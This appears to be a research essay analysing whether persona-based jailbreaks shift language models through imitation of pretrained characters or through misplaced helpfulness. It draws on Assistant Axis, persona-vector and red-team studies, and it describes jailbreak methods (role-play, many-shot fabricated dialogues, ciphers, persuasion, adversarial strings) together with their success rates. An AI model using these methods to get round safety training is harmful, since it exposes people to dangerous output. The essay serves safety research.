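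The wording of a persona also affects the success rate. The researchers tested ten paraphrases of each description on Llama 2 13B under LAA. The ranking of the five personalities stayed the same, but the average success rate for the agreeable persona was 18.4%, compared with 6% for the original wording.

The correlation of 0.94 between a refusal-related direction and jailbreak success also comes from this one combination of model and attack. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the same direction was applied to 15 everyday roles that users had shared online.

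## Whether the shift shows imitation of other characters or misplaced helpfulness

A persona-based jailbreak might move a model along the Assistant Axis because the model is imitating a character from pretraining, or because the assistant is playing a part out of misplaced helpfulness. These explanations differ on how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining, so studying base models could help distinguish them.

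### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B. They fed the base model the answers that the instruct model had written in its various roles, recorded the activations and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model, and the default assistant again fell at one end of PC1. (A direct comparison makes sense here because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the dimensions of the two models still roughly match.)

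The vectors for individual roles were even closer, with similarities above 0.99 between the two models. That may be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's activations tend to have a large part in common. Two different roles could also have a similarity near 1 unless that part is subtracted first. Lu and colleagues don't report the similarity for mismatched roles.

A bigger weakness is that the base model wrote none of the text. Predicting the next word depends on who is speaking, so we'd expect the base model to represent a pirate's monologue as a pirate's, whoever wrote it. The comparison shows that the base model's activations separate these characters along nearly the same directions as the instruct model's, but not that the base model would use those directions when writing as the characters itself.

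Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B (copies saved during pretraining), using text that each checkpoint had written. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished instruct model, even though the earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

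The prompts for the base model described a third person, Alex, who intended harm, and asked what Alex would do. So a direction taken from text about someone else changed how the instruct model answered in its own voice. This is what we'd expect if a chat model draws on characters from pretraining. But the study covers only four traits in small models, and it didn't extract the Assistant Axis.

Lu and colleagues also tested the axis in base models by steering. They extracted it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. A base model doesn't take instructions, so they gave each one the start of a sentence in which someone describes their job or character and let it continue. They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them.

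Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and significantly fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful, harmless human characters that the base model had already learned, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

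The direction therefore had a meaning before anyone had trained the model to refuse or obey, which favours imitation. But its assistant end represented a kind person in an advisory job, and such people help when asked. So that end seems to have included willingness to help from the start, as the misplaced-helpfulness explanation requires.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, develops the imitation view. Under this model, a language model learns a wide range of characters in pretraining, and post-training serves as evidence about which one is the assistant. Each training example makes characters who would have given that answer more likely and others less likely. Post-training narrows the range but leaves more than one character, so a prompt can still change how likely each one is.

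Bayes' rule shows how large such a shift could be:

P(character | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | character) × P(character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that post-training leaves a 99% chance that the speaker is an assistant who refuses and a 1% chance that it is a crooked information broker. If a role-play prompt is 500 times as likely to come before the broker's words as before the assistant's, the odds become 0.01 × 500 to 0.99, or about 5 to 1 in favour of the broker. If post-training had left the broker only a 0.01% chance, the same prompt would raise it to just under 5%. So a model could refuse almost everything under normal conditions and still comply after one paragraph of role-play.

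A jailbreak can work this way without naming a character. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes many-shot jailbreaking as filling the prompt with hundreds of fabricated dialogues. When the assistant in those dialogues answers every harmful request, the dialogues are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything. The model then continues as a more compliant version of the assistant rather than as a different character.

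Marks and colleagues explain some other jailbreaks as bugs. With access to a model's weights, an attacker can search for a string of near-gibberish that makes the reply likely to open with agreement. Marks and colleagues think the string corrupts the model's portrayal of the assistant, much as getting an author drunk would change what a character does. They doubt that it works by signalling a more compliant assistant. Once the reply has opened with agreement, the most likely continuation is to keep helping.

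The persona selection model is broader than the claim that jailbreaks replace the assistant with another character, which makes it harder to refute. Even if a jailbroken model stays near the assistant end, the persona selection model can still be correct, because a more compliant assistant is also a persona.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. One of their observations is hard to explain as simple imitation. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, with no dialogue around it, the model always changed the subject. If refusal came only from the assistant character, a text without an assistant in it shouldn't have led to anything like a refusal.

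In another test, Claude had to complete a user's message that proposed a coin flip to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base version typically gave the two results about equal probability. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is that the assistant's traits influence everything the model writes. If so, some safeguards would remain even if the model completely changed character, at least for the most dangerous requests.

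Other researchers have also found features that exist only after post-training, including some for refusal, although in one study such new features made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues don't know whether these features extend the assistant character or work independently of it. They add that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable to their view than it is.

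### The case for misplaced helpfulness

A role-play prompt is an instruction, and developers train chat models to follow instructions. Base models haven't learned to obey system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues wrote descriptions of Alex instead. The characters were available without post-training, but telling the model to become one didn't reliably elicit it.

Chat models also often behave like an assistant playing a part. When Lu and colleagues told the unsteered Gemma to be a judge and asked who it was, it called itself Judge LawBot and said it was an AI that couldn't give real legal advice. Llama was more likely to invent a person. As a planner it gave its name as Ethan Thompson, but as an economist it readily agreed that it was role-playing when asked. Danilov and colleagues found that role-played characters keep many of the assistant's SAE features, which is consistent with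 an assistant playing a part. None of these characters was harmful, though, and asking a model about role-playing encourages it to step out of the role.

Zhong and Li's "compliant persona" is perhaps the best evidence for this explanation. Half of the instructions used to produce it describe a very helpful assistant, one that answers as fully as an encyclopedia, treats vagueness as a failure of helpfulness and speaks as a knowledgeable professional would to a colleague. The resulting direction suppresses refusal but has a slightly positive cosine with the axis (about 0.1), so a model can stop refusing without leaving the assistant end.

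The cosine is positive at every reported layer from the eighth onwards in Llama, and at all of those layers except the last in Qwen2.5 7B. But the overlap is tiny. A cosine of 0.1 means that only 1% of the direction's squared length lies along the axis, so the result is much more informative about what the axis leaves out than about what its assistant end contains.

The assistant end must include harmlessness as well as any willingness to help. If it mostly represented willingness to comply, steering towards it should have produced more harmful answers, but it produced fewer. Models near the assistant end also very rarely gave harmful answers in the two-turn study, in which Lu and colleagues assigned a role before asking a harmful question.

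However, the two-turn result doesn't rule out misplaced helpfulness, because only the assigned role and a harmless first question varied before the harmful question. A model playing an evaluator received the same plain question about ransomware as a model playing a demon. Nothing in the evaluator's prompt gave it a special reason to help, so both explanations predict that it would refuse. A better test would keep the model at the assistant end and make the request itself more persuasive. Such a test matters because many harmful requests are how-to questions, and practical how-to questions tend to hold a model near that end.

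Activation capping provides a stronger objection. It roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, while the models' scores for following instructions stayed level or rose slightly. If jailbreaks worked only through obedience, a change that didn't reduce obedience shouldn't have weakened them. In one conversation, the capped Qwen kept playing the information broker but didn't supply the information the role was meant to provide. However, the instruction-following test mostly checks simple things such as length and format, so capping might still have changed the models' obedience to morally loaded instructions.

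### Jailbreaks that assign no character

The explanations differ most clearly when a jailbreak doesn't ask for role-play, and many don't. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed models. Nineteen hide the request and the answer in a cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role-play, planted instructions and adversarial strings. Some attacks combine methods, so a cipher attack may also include a character, but role-play is clearly not the main method in most of them.

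Persuasion can also jailbreak a model without giving it a character to play. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites research in which appeals to emotion, authority and logic substantially raised the success of jailbreaks, and in which stronger models were sometimes more susceptible. The greater susceptibility fits the idea that the assistant is responding to reasons, since stronger models follow arguments better, but they are presumably also better at playing characters.

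Persuasion still sometimes works on current models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested one-shot persuasion, in which the attacker gets no feedback and no second attempt. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. The success rate was 0.42% against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against the newer Fable 5.1.

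In their simplest forms, the two explanations make different predictions about where on the axis a successful attack leaves the model just before it replies:

| Attack | The model imitates a harmful character | The assistant is too willing to help |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt | Further from the assistant end than after a failed attack | About as far as in harmless role-play, whether or not the attack works |
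| Persuasive request | Well away from the assistant end | Near the assistant end |
| Encoded request | Well away from the assistant end | Near the assistant end |

The last row is the least useful. Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalisation as a second cause of jailbreaks, alongside competing objectives, and the survey of hosted models repeats it. A model may learn to read ciphers in pretraining even though its safety training doesn't cover them. It then answers because it fails to treat the request as dangerous, with no change of character and no conflict between helping and refusing. The code-based attack in *HARC* fits this account, since it suppressed the model's harm signal as well as its refusal signal. A high projection during a cipher attack would count against imitation but wouldn't show that the assistant was being too helpful.

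No study found so far measures any of these attacks on the Assistant Axis. The closest is a jailbreak that Yoo and colleagues ran in nine languages, which assigns the model the character of an outwardly friendly assistant with no ethics. The model's harmful answers lay well away from its default state, though their wording may explain part of the distance. If the axis measured only friendliness and willingness to help, the model should have stayed near the assistant end.

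A jailbreak that doesn't ask the model to play a character could still lower the projection through its form alone. A prompt in cipher looks unlike ordinary text, and emotional messages move a model away from the assistant even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Sending a harmless request in the same form would control for this. Suppose a plain harmless request has a projection of 9, a harmless request in cipher has 5 and a successful harmful one in cipher has 4. The cipher then accounts for 4 units of the 5-unit drop, leaving only 1 for a change of persona to explain. Appeals to authority or logic would make a cleaner test than emotional ones.

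### Obedience first, then imitation

With role-play prompts, misplaced helpfulness and imitation could both contribute to the shift, one after the other. When a user tells the model to play a fraudster, its training to follow instructions makes it begin. The model then draws on what it learned in pretraining about how a fraudster would talk, including a readiness to explain a fraud. Each line it writes in character makes the next more likely to be in character too, because the model treats its earlier lines as evidence of who is speaking.

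This account explains several results that neither view explains well alone. Base models already contained the characters but needed a different kind of prompt to produce them. Role-playing models keep calling themselves an AI, as we'd expect if the assistant takes on the role by agreeing to it. Capping can remove much of the harm while the model still accepts the part, because accepting the part and supplying its content are separate steps. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, a persona had little effect alone but a much larger one when combined with a scenario or instructions. This also fits the account, but many other kinds of interaction would produce the same pattern.

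Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results suggest why post-training doesn't prevent the second step. They used vectors from pretraining to steer copies of OLMo-3-7B saved after each stage of post-training. The first stage, which trains on example conversations, weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, weakened the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors, but both still worked. Post-training seems to make these characters less likely to appear without removing them.

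If obedience only gets the model to take on the role, it should matter less once the model is in character. One could test this by weakening instruction-following either before the reply begins, which should prevent harmful answers, or after a few sentences in character, which should do much less. Capping should still help then, because it acts on the character and not on the instruction. If weakening instruction-following worked equally well throughout, the assistant would have been complying all along, and the character would be little more than a writing style.

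Even that experiment couldn't distinguish an assistant that helps too readily from a model that has settled on a more compliant version of the assistant, because both would answer and have activations near the assistant end. The competing-objectives account describes the first as a conflict between goals, and the persona selection model describes the second as a change of persona, but it's not clear that these are different states of the model.
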